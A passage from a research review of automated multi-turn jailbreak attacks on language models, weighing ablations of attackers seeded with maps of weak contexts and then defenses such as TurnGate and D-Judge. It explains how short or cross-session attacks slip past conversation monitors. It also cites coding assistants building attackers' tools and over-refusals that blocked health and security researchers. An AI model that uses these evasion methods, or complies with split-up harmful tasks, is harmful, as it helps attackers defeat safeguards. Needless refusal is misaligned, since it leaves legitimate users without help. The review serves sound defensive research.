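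It is also unclear whether the 73% is a first-try rate. If each rewording of the last message uses one query, five queries cover the first conversation and two rewordings. ICON could then send at most 12 queries per request. But Lin and colleagues report an average of 13.5, so either a rewording uses more than one query or the count includes something else.

ICON's advantage also looks smaller in the averages than on the curve. ActorAttack used 36.2 queries on average, 2.7 times as many as ICON. ICON reached its peak success rate with fewer than 50,000 tokens, while ActorAttack used about 130,000 to reach its lower rate.

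### ICON's ablation

A better way to measure the map's value is to remove it and leave the rest of the attack unchanged. Lin and colleagues did this on Gemini 3 Pro by replacing the router's choice of context with a random one. They also removed other parts of ICON in separate tests. The middle column below follows from ICON's limits of three rewordings per context and one change of context.

| Version of ICON | Most attempts at the final message | Final success rate |
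|---|---|---|
| Complete | 8 | 92.5% |
| Random choice of context | 8 | 86.0% |
| No change of context | 4 | 84.5% |
| No rewording | 2 | 56.0% |

Random choice lowered the final success rate by 6.5 percentage points, or 13 of the 200 requests. If the two versions were equally good and the results were independent samples, chance would produce a difference this large about 4% of the time. The map probably helps, but the evidence is weak.

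Removing the rewording step lowered success by 36.5 points, more than five times as much. Part of this loss comes from fewer attempts, since the version without rewording gets two tries at the final message and the complete version gets eight. A control that repeated the message unchanged would show how much the new wording adds. Zhang and colleagues found that refinement had a moderate effect, which doesn't contradict this result because every version in their test could retry.

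The same figures suggest that a poor choice of context wasn't the main reason for ICON's early failures. The first conversation failed on about 100 of the 200 requests. Assuming that it did equally well in every version, changing the context once without rewording succeeded on 12 of those requests, while rewording within the original context, with three tries, succeeded on 69. Even with three tries, changing the context would have succeeded on only 32 if each try had worked on 12% of the remaining requests.

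These results measure final success, after rewording and a change of context could correct a bad start. The map should matter most in the first conversation, so its effect there may be larger than 6.5 points. A map built on Claude may also help more on Claude than on Gemini.

However, the ablation removes the router's reasoning as well as the map. ICON's router is a language model instructed to treat the map as guidance and reason independently, whereas the ablation chooses a context at random. The missing control is a router that picks a context without the map. If it did as well as the complete version, the preliminary study would have added nothing.

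Answer quality also fell with random choice, from an average StrongREJECT score of 67.3 out of 100 with the router to 59.4. Lin and colleagues interpret this as a shift toward shallow jailbreaks, which avoid a refusal but give a poor answer. However, more than half of the drop comes from the additional failures, which the average includes. Among successful attacks alone, the average fell from about 72 to 68.

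### Other tests with and without stored knowledge

Several other attacks have similar ablations. The table gives each attack's success rate with and without its stored knowledge, and the source of that knowledge.

| Attack | Target | Requests | Budget per request | Source of knowledge | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICON | Gemini 3 Pro | 200, from three benchmarks | Two contexts, three rewordings in each | Earlier study on Claude | 86.0% | 92.5% |
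| AutoRedTeamer | GPT-4o | 240, from HarmBench | Limit not stated; 16 to 24 model calls on average | The test itself | 43% | 69% |
| PLAGUE | o3 | 200, from HarmBench | Six queries per attempt, best of two attempts | The test itself | 58.2% | 66.2% |
| PLAGUE | Claude Opus 4.1 | Same | Same | The test itself | 31.0% | 31.8% |
| Mastermind | GPT-5 | 50, from HarmBench | Ten turns per conversation | Separate requests on a Llama model | 56%, or about 36% | 66% |
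| R³ | GPT-4o and Llama-3-8B | HarmBench and a smaller set | Five runs of up to 20 queries | The current run | 36.1% | 51.1% |

Stored knowledge raised the success rate in every row, by less than one point to 30 points. The rows aren't comparable because the targets, judges, budgets and type of stored knowledge differ across attacks.

**AutoRedTeamer** has the largest clear gain. Zhou and colleagues found that removing its memory lowered the success rate by 26 percentage points and raised the average number of model calls from 16 to 24. That works out to about 23 calls per success with the memory and 56 without it. Tokens per success roughly doubled, from 28,000 to 60,000.

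AutoRedTeamer's ablation includes the control that ICON's lacks. AutoRedTeamer succeeded on 12% of requests when it chose attacks at random, 43% when a language model chose them without the memory, and 69% when the model also had the memory. The model's own judgment therefore accounts for 31 points of the 57-point gain over random choice, and the stored results account for the other 26. If ICON's gain divided the same way, its map would account for only about three of the 6.5 points.

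AutoRedTeamer's memory starts empty and fills during the test. Zhou and colleagues show that the system chose different attacks in the last tenth of the requests than in the first. The 69% is an average over early and late requests, so it may understate how well the attack does with a full memory. The library consists mostly of ways to rewrite a single message, so the result may not apply to multi-turn attacks.

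**PLAGUE** gained much less from retrieving past successes. On o3, retrieval added 8.0 points under a yes-or-no judge, while giving the attacker feedback on its failed messages added 12.0. On Claude Opus 4.1, retrieval added only 0.8 points, or fewer than two requests. Replacing PLAGUE's method for its final messages with Crescendo's, along with the related settings, brought the rate on that model to 46.7%.

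The ablation in *PLAGUE* compares retrieval with no retrieval, so it doesn't show whether the retrieved examples need to come from similar requests. A planner might do just as well with two past successes picked at random.

PLAGUE also had a higher final success rate than GOAT, but it didn't use fewer queries. On o3, the complete PLAGUE attack succeeded 66.2% of the time and averaged 3.85 queries to the target. GOAT, which has neither a planner nor a growing library, succeeded 44.5% of the time and averaged 3.08 queries. The extra queries seem worthwhile, but these results don't show that stored knowledge made the attack quicker.

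*Knowledge-Driven Multi-Turn Jailbreaking on Large Language Models* reports two different success rates for **Mastermind** without its stored knowledge. In a test that added the parts of the attack one at a time, the attack succeeded on 56% of requests before the knowledge was added and 66% afterward. That is a difference of five requests out of 50, which could easily be chance. In a test that varied the amount of stored knowledge, the success rate rose from about 36% with none to 66% with all of it.

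The 30-point gain is too large to be chance, but the attack it starts from may be weaker than the version that scored 56%, which analyzes its failures and revises its plan. An attack that searches for combinations of stored strategies has little to search when none are stored, and it may not revise its plan in the same way. If so, an attacker without stored knowledge could recover most of the difference by learning from its failures during the attack, and the 10-point gain is the better estimate.

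The choice of model to plan the attack mattered at least as much as the seeded knowledge. Mastermind succeeded on about 65% of requests against GPT-5 with DeepSeek V3 as the planner, and on about 30% with Llama 3.3 70B. A store of strategies may help little if the planner can't apply them well.

**R³** isn't seeded, since each run starts with no memory, but its ablation shows how much an attacker can learn during a run. When R³ deleted failed messages and kept no record of them, it succeeded on 36.1% of requests. Telling the attacker why each message had failed raised this to 48.3%, and replacing the transcript with R³'s summary raised it to 51.1%. The complete attack also used 20% fewer tokens than the version that kept no record of failures.

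These percentages give two benchmarks equal weight, although one appears to have 90 requests and the other only 15. One request in the smaller set changes the average by 3.3 points, so the difference between 48.3% and 51.1% means little. The gain from remembering failures is larger, but it would be more convincing with a bigger second benchmark. Novikova and colleagues gave every version the same number of queries, so extra tries can't explain the gain.

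R³ is therefore a demanding baseline for seeding. An attacker with no advance knowledge can still learn from its first few failures, so a prior is useful only to the extent that it improves on what the attacker would learn that way.

### Transfer to other models

A prior saves more queries if it works on models other than the one used to build it. To test this, Lin and colleagues took prompts that had jailbroken one model and sent them unchanged to others. The success rates they highlight range from 67.9%, for prompts that had jailbroken GPT-4o and were sent to Qwen-Max, to 95.9%, for prompts that had jailbroken Claude Sonnet 4.5 and were sent to GPT-4o.

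These are high rates for a single attempt, but they cover only requests that had already succeeded on the first model, which are probably easier than average. They also measure the reuse of a finished conversation on the same request. An attacker with a new request has no such conversation, so the results provide little evidence about whether ICON's map transfers.

Qwen-Max also shows that a model can be easy to attack directly and still resist transferred prompts. ICON succeeded on all 200 requests when it attacked Qwen-Max directly, and Lin and colleagues suggest that the transfer rate was lower because of filters specific to that model. It may also have been lower because the direct attack could reword its messages and change context, while the transferred prompts were tried only once.

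Mastermind's developers argue that its knowledge transfers because an attack built with a Llama model did about as well on other models. It succeeded on 92% of HarmBench requests against the Llama model, 95% against Qwen 2.5 72B and 93% against GPT-4o, but only 67% against Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 60% against GPT-5. These rates measure the whole attack, so they don't show whether the stored knowledge contributed. Measuring transfer requires also testing the attack on each target without that knowledge. The ablation did this for GPT-5 and found that the knowledge raised the success rate by between 10 and 30 points, so at least some of it probably transfers.

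A strategy library that takes many queries to build can also be almost useless against a resistant target. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, AutoDAN-Turbo used about 60,000 queries to build its library. It then succeeded on 96% of requests against Mixtral-8x7B, with an average of three queries each. Against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it succeeded on 2% and used 258 queries per request.

### Transfer to other benchmarks

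Mastermind's store comes from practice requests that are in neither of the benchmarks used to test it, so the benchmark results are a reasonable test of transfer to new requests. The second benchmark, StrongREJECT, is a set of 60 requests released with the scoring method of the same name. On the five targets tested with both benchmarks, Mastermind's average success rate was 92.2% on HarmBench and 90.8% on StrongREJECT.

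The StrongREJECT requests were much easier for other attacks, which may partly explain this apparently near-perfect transfer. Crescendo's average on the same five targets rose from 34.8% on HarmBench to 79.2% on StrongREJECT. Mastermind was already above 90% on HarmBench and had little room to improve, so the comparison could hide a loss from less relevant knowledge.

The same question applies to trained attackers. SEMA-Auto succeeded less often on HarmBench than on AdvBench, which could be because HarmBench's requests were unfamiliar or because they were harder. Feng and colleagues trained it on 416 of AdvBench's 520 requests. Comparing its success rates on those requests and the other 104 would help separate the two explanations, because both groups come from the same benchmark.

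### Overlap between the prior and the test

A prior can also look better than it is if its developers test it on the same requests they used to build it. ICON's preliminary study used 50 requests from JailbreakRadar, ten in each of five categories. ICON's test set of 200 requests includes 80 of JailbreakRadar's 160. Lin and colleagues describe removing near-duplicates within the test set, but they don't describe any step to keep the preliminary and test requests separate.

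If they drew the two sets independently, the expected overlap is

50 × 80 / 160 = 25 requests.

The overlap would also be 25 if each category in the study matched a single JailbreakRadar category. Each JailbreakRadar category contains only ten requests, so the study would have used all ten, including the five in the test set.

An overlap of this size can't explain ICON's high success rate. Even if ICON succeeded on all 25 shared requests against Gemini 3 Pro, it still succeeded on 160 of the other 175, or 91.4%. But the overlap could affect the estimate of how much the map helps. ICON had only 13 fewer successes when it chose contexts at random, and all 13 could be among the shared requests.

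The map probably doesn't contain enough detail for that. It records how well five contexts worked for each of five categories, averaged over ten requests. A category's average reveals little about any one request in it. The overlap is therefore a reason to repeat the ablation with new requests, but it isn't strong evidence that the gain is false.

Overlap is a bigger concern for attacks that store detailed examples. PLAGUE's library of successful questions grows during the test, so attacks on later requests can reuse questions that worked on similar earlier ones. This may be realistic for an attacker with many related requests, but the gain would probably be smaller for someone with only one. PLAGUE also reports averages over three runs. If the library carried over between runs, the later runs could have retrieved successful questions for the same requests.

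AutoRedTeamer has a related problem. It uses part of HarmBench to choose which new attacks to add to its library, and its main results also come from HarmBench, so the selection may favor attacks that suit this benchmark. But the versions with and without memory use the same library, so this shouldn't by itself create the 26-point difference between them.

### Repeated sampling without a list of strategies

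The ablations above mostly compare having stored knowledge with having none. An attacker without stored knowledge can also use its queries to repeat one general strategy, relying on chance to vary the conversation. Zhang and colleagues compared this approach with working through a list of different strategies.

The two versions of the attack both used X-Teaming's refinement and flow control, but they generated messages differently. One used Crescendo's method, with the same strategy in every run. The other used X-Teaming's method, with a different plan from a prepared list each time. The Crescendo version reached a high success rate within the first few runs, while the X-Teaming version improved more gradually. After enough runs, the two had similar success rates.

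The test doesn't isolate the effect of having a list, because the two versions also write their messages differently. Crescendo's message generation was the strongest in the earlier ablation, so it may have compensated for the lack of different strategies. Running X-Teaming's message generation repeatedly with a single plan would be a cleaner comparison.

A language model writes X-Teaming's list of strategies for each request, with no record of what has worked before, so the list isn't a prior in the usual sense either. X-Teaming might have caught up with Crescendo sooner if the list had put the most promising strategy first.

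Even so, the result weakens the case that an attacker needs to know a model's weak contexts in advance to reach a high success rate. Given enough runs, repeated sampling may find a successful conversation anyway. Seeding would then help by finding one sooner, which would matter most to attackers who can make only a few queries.

### A test that would isolate seeding

To measure the value of a prior, researchers would have to change what the attacker knows and keep everything else the same. MT-JailBench's interchangeable modules would suit such a test. A useful experiment would compare at least five versions of one attack:

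| Version | Choice of context | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Any context, with equal probability | The baseline |
| Unaided model | A language model chooses without stored results | The model's own judgment |
| Seeded | The same model chooses with the map | The added value of the map |
| Shuffled map | The same model sees a map with its entries swapped | Whether the map's content matters |
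| Repeated best context | The single best context every time | Whether an attacker needs to match contexts to requests |

All five would use the same attacker model, judge and query limits. The judge would score every reply, and a separate judge would check the successes. The requests would have to be new, with no near-duplicates of those used to build the map. Changing benchmarks isn't enough, because the existing ones share many requests.

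The researchers would then report the success rate of the first conversation, the cumulative success rate after each query, and the success rate at the end of a large query budget. If the seeded attack leads early and the others later catch up, the map saves queries but doesn't make the attack succeed on more requests. If the seeded attack stays ahead however long the others search, the map probably supplied something the other attacks couldn't find.

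The test would need more requests than most of the studies above used. If the samples were independent, it would need about 350 requests per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference like the one in ICON's ablation (86.0% versus 92.5%). Using the same requests for every version and running each several times should reduce that number. Differences in the success rate of the first conversation may be larger and so easier to detect.

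The researchers would also need to test the map, without updating it, on a later release of the target. Suppose the map raises first-conversation success by 20 points on the release used to build it and by five points on the next. The map would have lost three-quarters of its benefit, even if the attack's overall success rate had barely changed. Running all five versions on both models would show whether the map has gone out of date or the target has become harder to attack in every context.

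The last requirement is to count the cost of building the prior. If it takes B queries to build, and the attack needs c₀ queries per success without it and c₁ with it, the prior pays for itself after

B / (c₀ − c₁)

successes. This can be a large number even when the finished attack is very efficient. In Zhou and colleagues' tests on GPT-4o, AutoDAN-Turbo needed about 8 queries per success and AutoRedTeamer about 23. But AutoDAN-Turbo had used roughly 60,000 queries in preparation, compared with 82 for AutoRedTeamer, so it would need about 3,900 successes to make up the difference. The target's developer would have to leave the model unchanged for that long, or the attacker would have to pay part of the cost again.

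## Defending against fast and seeded attacks

An attacker who starts in a context where the model is weak sends fewer messages and abandons fewer conversations before succeeding. This leaves less evidence for the many defenses that use those messages and abandoned conversations to detect attacks. The effect on each defense depends on the data it uses and when it can act.

| Defense | What it reads | When it can act | Effect of cutting the attack to two turns |
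|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | The conversation so far | While the model writes each reply | Small, if the training data include short attacks |
| Filter on single messages | The latest message | Before the model replies | Often helps the filter, because each message reveals more |
| Conversation classifier | All messages so far, sometimes with the replies | At every turn | Weakens classifiers that need to see a trend |
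| Reply check | The drafted reply, sometimes with the history | Before the user sees the reply | Small |
| Account monitoring | Many conversations by one user | Usually afterward | Weakens it if there are also fewer failed attempts |

Suppose a filter blocks any message with a risk score of 0.5 or more, while a conversation classifier adds up the scores and stops the conversation when the total reaches 1. A ten-turn attack whose messages each score 0.15 gets past the filter, but the classifier stops the attack at turn seven. A two-turn attack with scores of 0.3 and 0.6 stays below the classifier's limit, but the filter blocks its second message. If both messages score 0.4, the attack gets past both defenses, and only the model's own refusal or a check on the reply can stop it. Seeding makes this case more likely if the attacker knows a context in which the request looks mild.

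Multi-turn attacks are usually hard to detect from the first message. *THRD* (2026) reports that over 70% of them evaded detection at the first turn. The defense it describes combines the risk of the latest message with the history and the reply. If a two-turn attack evades detection at the first turn, the defender has only one more message and its reply in which to detect it.

According to *Conf-Guard* (2026), most classifiers can't use conversation history because they were designed for single turns. Conf-Guard uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that sets the alarm threshold from a calibration sample, which in this case includes malicious conversations. The method's guarantees generally hold only for conversations that resemble the sample, so a threshold calibrated on long attacks may not suit two-turn ones.

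Other recent defenses read the whole dialogue. *SpecGuard* (2026) lists several that accumulate a risk estimate or combine signs of intent across turns, and proposes explicit, machine-checkable rules about the course of a conversation. *TRACE* (2026), a defense unrelated to the attacker of the same name, looks for cues throughout the conversation, scores two hypotheses about it and chooses how to respond. A method that reassesses all the evidence at each turn should handle short attacks better than one that responds only after small risks add up.

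But neither kind of defense can use messages from a different conversation. The effective-horizon tests showed that an attacker can often work out an attack in one conversation and replay only its ending in another.

### Safety training on whole conversations

Refusal training needs no separate monitor, and it still works when someone runs the model privately. Developers extend it to multi-turn attacks by training models on attack conversations. Rahman and colleagues released a set of these conversations, XGuard-Train, along with X-Teaming.

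The labels in such sets mostly apply to a whole conversation or example, as He and colleagues point out. The model may not learn which turn made the conversation dangerous, so it may miss a risk that builds up early or respond so broadly that it becomes less helpful. Developers usually have to mix in ordinary helpful conversations to keep the model from refusing too much.

X-Teaming still succeeded on nearly every request against the Llama-3 model hardened in this way when it had enough plans to try. The test was small and allowed many plans, so the training may still have made attacks take more effort.

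Two newer methods described by He and colleagues train on more than finished attacks. MUSE-D also uses high-risk turns from the middle of a conversation, and MAGIC trains an attacker and a defender against each other. MAGIC could help with fast attacks in particular, because if the attacker learns to succeed in two turns, the defender gets two-turn examples to learn from.

### TurnGate

TurnGate is a monitor that reads the conversation and the model's drafted reply, then either passes the reply on or replaces it with a refusal. Shen, Wei and colleagues designed it to stop attackers who collect an answer in harmless-looking pieces (*One Turn Too Late*, 2026).

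It looks for the first turn at which the user would have enough information to carry out the harmful goal. If g is the goal and r_t is the drafted reply, that turn is

t* = min{t : S(H_{t−1}, q_t, r_t, g) = 1},

where S is 1 if the conversation, including the draft, is sufficient for g and 0 otherwise. In the detective novel example, one reply might reveal that the murderer is left-handed, and a later one that only one guest is. Neither names the culprit, but the second completes the answer. If the second reply had discussed clues only in general terms, the same question would have been harmless. A monitor that reads only the user's messages can't tell these two cases apart.

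Shen and colleagues generated 8,000 harmful and 8,000 benign conversations about chemistry and cybersecurity. The benign ones are hard to distinguish from attacks because they use similar technical vocabulary for legitimate purposes. The researchers then trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to make the right decision at each turn. The table compares TurnGate with other monitors on conversations held out from training.

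| Monitor | Attacks missed | Attacks blocked early | Attacks blocked at t* | Benign conversations blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 99.8% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Qwen Guard | 78.8% | 9.2% | 12.0% | 13.7% |
| GPT-5.2, reading messages and replies | 78.7% | 7.3% | 13.9% | 17.4% |
| GPT-5.2, reading only the user's messages | 41.2% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 35.2% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained on whole-conversation labels | 8.9% | 62.9% | 28.2% | 39.1% |
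| TurnGate | 17.7% | 40.9% | 41.4% | 16.6% |

TurnGate stopped 82.3% of the attacks in time, about half of them earlier than necessary. Shen and colleagues count an early block as a partial failure because the user might still have been harmless at that point. But blocking a real attacker early has no downside, and the last column already measures the harm to legitimate users.

Training on individual turns seems to explain more of TurnGate's advantage than access to the replies does. When GPT-5.2 could read the replies, it blocked fewer benign conversations but missed nearly twice as many attacks. Qwen3-4B without any training missed 70.8% of attacks and blocked 24.7% of benign conversations, and TurnGate improved on both rates.

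The test favors TurnGate because the same automated attacker produced the training and test conversations. When Shen and colleagues trained TurnGate on chemistry and tested it on cybersecurity, it missed 50.3% of attacks, compared with 20.8% for a version trained on cybersecurity. When they trained it on cybersecurity and tested it on chemistry, it missed 41.2%, compared with 11.8% for a version trained on chemistry. The share of missed attacks more than doubled in both cases, though they call the overall loss moderate.

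In another test, an attacker could respond to TurnGate's blocks by going back and trying another route. With five tries, the attacker succeeded on 26% of requests. With 25 tries, it succeeded on nearly 68%, compared with about 77% against the next-best monitor shown. However, the provider could treat each block as a warning and restrict the account.

A two-turn attack shouldn't weaken TurnGate much, because the monitor checks whether the drafted reply would complete a harmful answer, however short the conversation is. It can miss an attack if the user got the other pieces of that answer elsewhere.

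### Training TurnGate on the current turn

In TurnGate's original training, the learning signal for each decision includes the rewards from every later turn. Wei and colleagues tested whether those later rewards are necessary. They limited the signal for turn i to

A_i = R_i + R_{i+1} + … + R_{min(i+K, T)},

where R_j is the reward at turn j, T is the last turn and K is the number of later turns that count. With K at 0, TurnGate learns only from the reward for its current decision.

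At the original alarm threshold, performance generally improved as K increased. But when the researchers used validation data to choose a separate threshold for each version, the differences almost disappeared. The combined score for stopping attacks and passing harmless conversations had a standard deviation of only 0.16% across versions, and TurnGate did nearly as well with K at 0 as with all later rewards included. The longer windows had mostly shifted the monitor's scores relative to the fixed threshold, without making it much better at telling attacks from harmless conversations.

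This result applies only to training rewards. Every version still read the full conversation, so the result doesn't show that a monitor could do as well by reading only the latest turn. All the versions also started from a model that had already learned from turn-by-turn labels. Each decision here has its own right answer, as SEMA-Auto's decision to stop does, which may be why the later rewards added so little.

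### Misleading the attacker's judge

*D-Judge* (Gong, Wei and colleagues, 2026) presents a defense that makes the feedback from an attack's in-loop judge unreliable. A language model rewrites each of the target's replies to look more harmful to a judge, and a check rejects any rewrite that changes the meaning.

Suppose the attack advances only when a reply beats the best score so far, and the defender rewrites a harmless first reply so that it scores 4 instead of 2. A later reply that scores 3 then looks like a step backward, so the attacker wastes retries on a message that was making progress. If the rewritten reply scores 5, the attack stops without getting anything useful.

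Gong and colleagues tested D-Judge on GPT-4o with five multi-turn and two single-turn attacks, and it lowered the success rate of all seven. Rewriting only the first reply substantially reduced X-Teaming's success. They report only a small loss of performance on harmless tasks.

D-Judge doesn't remove harmful content, so if the target complies, the rewritten reply still contains the answer. The defense depends on the attacker needing several rounds of feedback, and a well-seeded attack may not need them. It should also do little against a static attacker such as SEMA, or against a person who reads the replies. The rewritten replies might mislead SEMA-Auto at first, but an attacker trained against a target with D-Judge could learn to allow for them.

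### Cisco's tests of commercial models

Conley and Chang (2026) tested 15 closed models from five developers in *Proprietary Problems*, a study for the networking and security company Cisco. They sent each model 2,006 single-turn prompts and ran 6,986 multi-turn attacks in total. They tested the models without the system prompts and content filters that a finished product may add. The table shows some of the results.

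| Model | Single-turn ASR | Multi-turn ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% |

A low single-turn rate doesn't guarantee a low multi-turn rate. But the two tests used different attacks, so the gap between the two columns doesn't measure the effect of adding turns. All three of Amazon's Nova models did better in the multi-turn test, which would be odd if both tests used the same requests and differed only in length.

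The ranking of the more resistant models is also uncertain. The multi-turn attacks came from only 1,456 conversations, about 97 per model, and each conversation contained nearly five attacks on average. If attacks in the same conversation tend to succeed or fail together, the margin of error on a 12% success rate could be about six percentage points, compared with three if the attacks were independent. Eight of the 15 models had rates between 7.89% and 16.20%.

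In July 2026, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Cisco researchers had bypassed the safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns. *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026) summarizes that report. The report is evidence that short attacks on these products exist, but without the number of attempts we can't tell how often they work. The article's headline adds that success rates reached 88%, but that figure probably doesn't describe any of the three chatbots, because it matches the May result for Grok with reasoning off.

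Gliha and Freeman (2026) report in *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report* that the US Government Accountability Office also got around safeguards on four major platforms.

Conley and Chang conclude that companies need defenses outside the model, including runtime filters and monitoring. Cisco has a commercial interest in that conclusion because the findings feed into its own AI Defense product (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The TurnGate results partly support the conclusion but also show how much an outside monitor can miss.

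### Mapping weak contexts before release

In Cisco's tests, the success rate of each of five broad attack strategies differed by 80 to 89 percentage points between the most and least vulnerable models. Averaged over all the models, the strategies' success rates differed by only about ten points. A general list of dangerous strategies is therefore a poor substitute for testing each model.

A developer can map the weak contexts that a seeded attacker would want to know, and do so more accurately than the attacker could. It can run every request in every context several times and record both failures and successes, with no risk of losing an account. Trained attackers such as SEMA-Auto can also look for weaknesses that nobody has listed.

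The developer can then add examples from the weak contexts to the safety training data. Nihal and colleagues found that training against one kind of conversation protected mainly against that kind, so each weak context probably needs its own examples. The data should also include legitimate conversations in the same contexts, like the harmless look-alikes in WildJailbreak.

Fixing the weakest contexts also makes an attacker's stored knowledge misleading. In the five-context model described earlier, if the developer fixes the context that a perfect map recommends and another one still works, the attacker needs an average of 3.5 tries instead of one. An attacker who notices the change can discard the map, so the fix only delays the attack.

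Each new version needs the same tests, because training can fix one context and weaken another. Conley and Chang recommend that developers publish success rates by strategy with every release. They also suggest holding back a release if the success rate rises by more than three points for any of the most effective single-turn techniques or any of the most vulnerable types of content.

Three points is probably too strict a limit for such small parts of the test. Conley and Chang chose it because the margin of error on a model's overall single-turn rate, measured across all 2,006 prompts, was at most 2.11 points. For a technique with 200 prompts and a 30% success rate, the margin would be about six points, and the margin on the difference between two releases would be larger still unless both were tested on the same prompts. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 15% in one context,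 a developer would need about 680 independent attempts on each version. Testing 20 contexts would take 13,600 conversations per version, which a developer could manage but which would be conspicuous if an outsider ran them through a commercial API.

One drawback of publishing the results is that attackers can use a table of each strategy's success rate against a model to choose where to start. A developer could reduce this risk by fixing the worst weaknesses before publishing, or by giving the details only to auditors and large customers.

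### The cost of wrongful refusals

Making the model more cautious whenever a weak context appears is the simplest defense, but it would interrupt far more legitimate users than attackers. Most people who ask for help with research or fiction have legitimate reasons, so this would happen even with a fairly accurate monitor.

Suppose 100 of 100,000 conversations in a context are attacks. A monitor with TurnGate's error rates would stop about 82 attacks and block about 16,600 legitimate conversations, or roughly 200 for each attack it stopped. To block no more legitimate conversations than attacks, it would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.08%. The real ratio could be lower, because Shen and colleagues chose benign conversations that resemble attacks. It could be higher if attacks are rarer than one in a thousand.

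Wrongful refusals can do serious harm. Constantin reports that Claude blocked researchers from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention during a hantavirus outbreak. According to *The story behind the intelligence*, by Cisco's threat research group Talos, the AI company Hugging Face was investigating a breach in July 2026 when its main cloud-hosted language model refused to analyze the forensic data, which delayed the response. Talos calls this a "safety penalty", since attackers can use models without such restrictions.

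Developers have to decide how many of these errors to accept. An Anthropic safety leader quoted in Ynetnews' *AI chatbots showed scientists how to make biological weapons, NYT reports* said the company accepts "some over-refusal out of an abundance of caution" on biology. According to a *Wall Street Journal* account cited in The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, OpenAI executives worried about blocking health researchers and told staff that models shouldn't refuse too often.

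A developer can block fewer legitimate users by checking conversations in weak contexts more closely instead of refusing them. A classifier that needs little compute could send these conversations to a slower, more accurate monitor. If the classifier flagged 5% of legitimate conversations and the monitor blocked 5% of those, the system would block 0.25% of legitimate conversations. Each stage would also miss some attacks, so the two together would catch fewer than either one alone.

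A system can also respond to a suspicious conversation with a partial answer instead of a refusal. An answer that leaves out the dangerous details may still help a novelist or a student. Shen and colleagues suggest this as a future direction for TurnGate, which currently can only pass or block a reply. A partial answer wouldn't help a researcher who needs those details, so some products may also need a way to verify professional users.

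### Tasks split across sessions

Even a perfect classifier can't detect an attack that is visible only across several conversations if it checks each one separately. Li and colleagues list splitting a goal across sessions among the four main ways to organize a multi-turn jailbreak, and criminals already do this.

Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this* (dated August 4, 2026 by Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks Across Multiple Sessions*) examines prompt logs that attackers left on computers running AI coding tools such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. Some attackers divided risky work between sessions and files, so that each part looked harmless enough for the model to complete. Others claimed to have permission, and the models often accepted this without proof. Talos found no sophisticated technical tricks.

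In one case, the model began to refuse only after it had built a working version of the attacker's tool. TurnGate is designed to prevent such late refusals, but it would need information about work from earlier sessions to do so reliably.

Talos doesn't give a success rate, and its sample includes only people who carelessly left their logs where researchers could find them. More careful attackers may behave differently, and people who gave up after a refusal may have left fewer logs. The cases still show that attackers can get useful results without an automated attack or a map of weak contexts.

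Account monitoring is the natural defense because it can connect sessions and detect the failed attempts that come before a short, successful attack. Seeding leaves fewer failures to detect. In the five-context model, a prior that is right 60% of the time cuts the average number of failed conversations from two to one.

Action based on monitoring also tends to come late. According to The Decoder, OpenAI suspended the accounts of users who had asked for dangerous biological information, but some of them had already received step-by-step answers. Suspension can still stop further requests and make repeated testing harder.

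An attacker can also divide the work between several accounts or providers, so that no company has the whole record. Providers could share warnings about suspicious users, but this would raise privacy problems and could spread one company's false alarms to the others. None of this helps once the attacker moves to a model without safeguards. Talos watched one person switch to such a model after a refusal, and the second model completed the task.
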